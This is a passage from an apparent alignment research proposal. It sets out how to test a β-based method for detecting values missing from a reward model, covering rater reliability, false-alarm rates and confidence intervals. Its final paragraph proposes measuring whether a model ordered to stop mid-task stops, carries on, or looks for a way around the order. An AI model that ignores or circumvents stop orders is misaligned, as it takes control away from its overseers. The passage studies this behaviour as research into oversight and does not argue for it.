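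Researchers could test the method directly by withholding a known value from a model's training, correcting the model on that value, and counting how often the method detects that the value is missing. They would need values with clear rules, such as protecting a third party's private details or never inventing a quotation, so that they know which of two answers each value favours. They would train one reward model on comparisons that cover all the values, and each additional model on comparisons that leave out one value.

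Removing a value such as privacy from the comparisons doesn't remove it from the language model, which learned about it from its original training data. This version would therefore test for values missing from the reward. To test for missing concepts, the researchers would have to train a small language model from scratch on filtered text, which is harder to filter thoroughly than the comparisons.

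People would then judge pairs of answers that differ on one value at a time. The pairs should not come only from the model's highest-scoring answers, for the same reason that ordinary edits are hard to interpret. Suppose people make 30 judgements for each value, the two scores in a pair always differ by 2 points, and the method flags a value if people choose the higher-scoring answer 21 times or fewer. Under the reward-model formula, this is the same as flagging any value whose estimated β is below about 0.5.

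| What the judgements concern | Chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer | Chance of a flag |
|---|---|---|
| A known value, careful raters | 88% | 0.7% |
| A withheld value, careful raters | 50% | 99% |
| A known value, careless raters | 60% | 91% |

Thirty judgements are plenty if the raters are careful, but if they are careless, the estimate raises a false alarm nine times in ten. A second judgement of each pair would help to show whether a flag comes from the withheld value or from careless raters. If careful raters apply the withheld value correctly 88% of the time, two of them agree on 79% of pairs, compared with only 52% for two careless raters. The experiment should therefore report false alarms separately for careful raters, careless raters, and groups with opposite views.

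For measuring the detection rate, the number of values matters more than the number of judgements. If the estimate detects nine of ten withheld values, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If it detects 90 of 100, the interval narrows to 82–95%. The researchers should also set the threshold on some values and test it on others, which the robot studies did not do.

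The researchers should withhold some values that usually coincide with a known one. For example, answers that protect privacy may also tend to be polite. A reward model that knows only politeness would then predict most judgements about privacy, and the estimate would probably not show that a value was missing until the researchers added polite answers that reveal someone's address. They could measure how many such answers are needed to detect the missing value. They should also run ensemble disagreement and distributional preference learning on the same data to find out whether β adds anything to existing methods.

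The last stage would test whether acting on a flag is useful. One copy of the language model would train on all the corrections as usual, a second would learn less from corrections with a low β, and a third would ask people for their reasons before learning anything. The researchers would then check whether each copy had learned the withheld value, applied it in unfamiliar situations, and changed its behaviour on the other values. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the copy that receives reasons would do best.

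The experiment should also include orders to stop. A model could be halfway through a coding task when somebody tells it to stop for a reason that involves the withheld value. The researchers would record how often it stops, carries on, or looks for a way around the order, with and without the flag. They would need to repeat the test with orders that the model's known values explain, because a flag that made it stop only for unexplained orders would be of little use.
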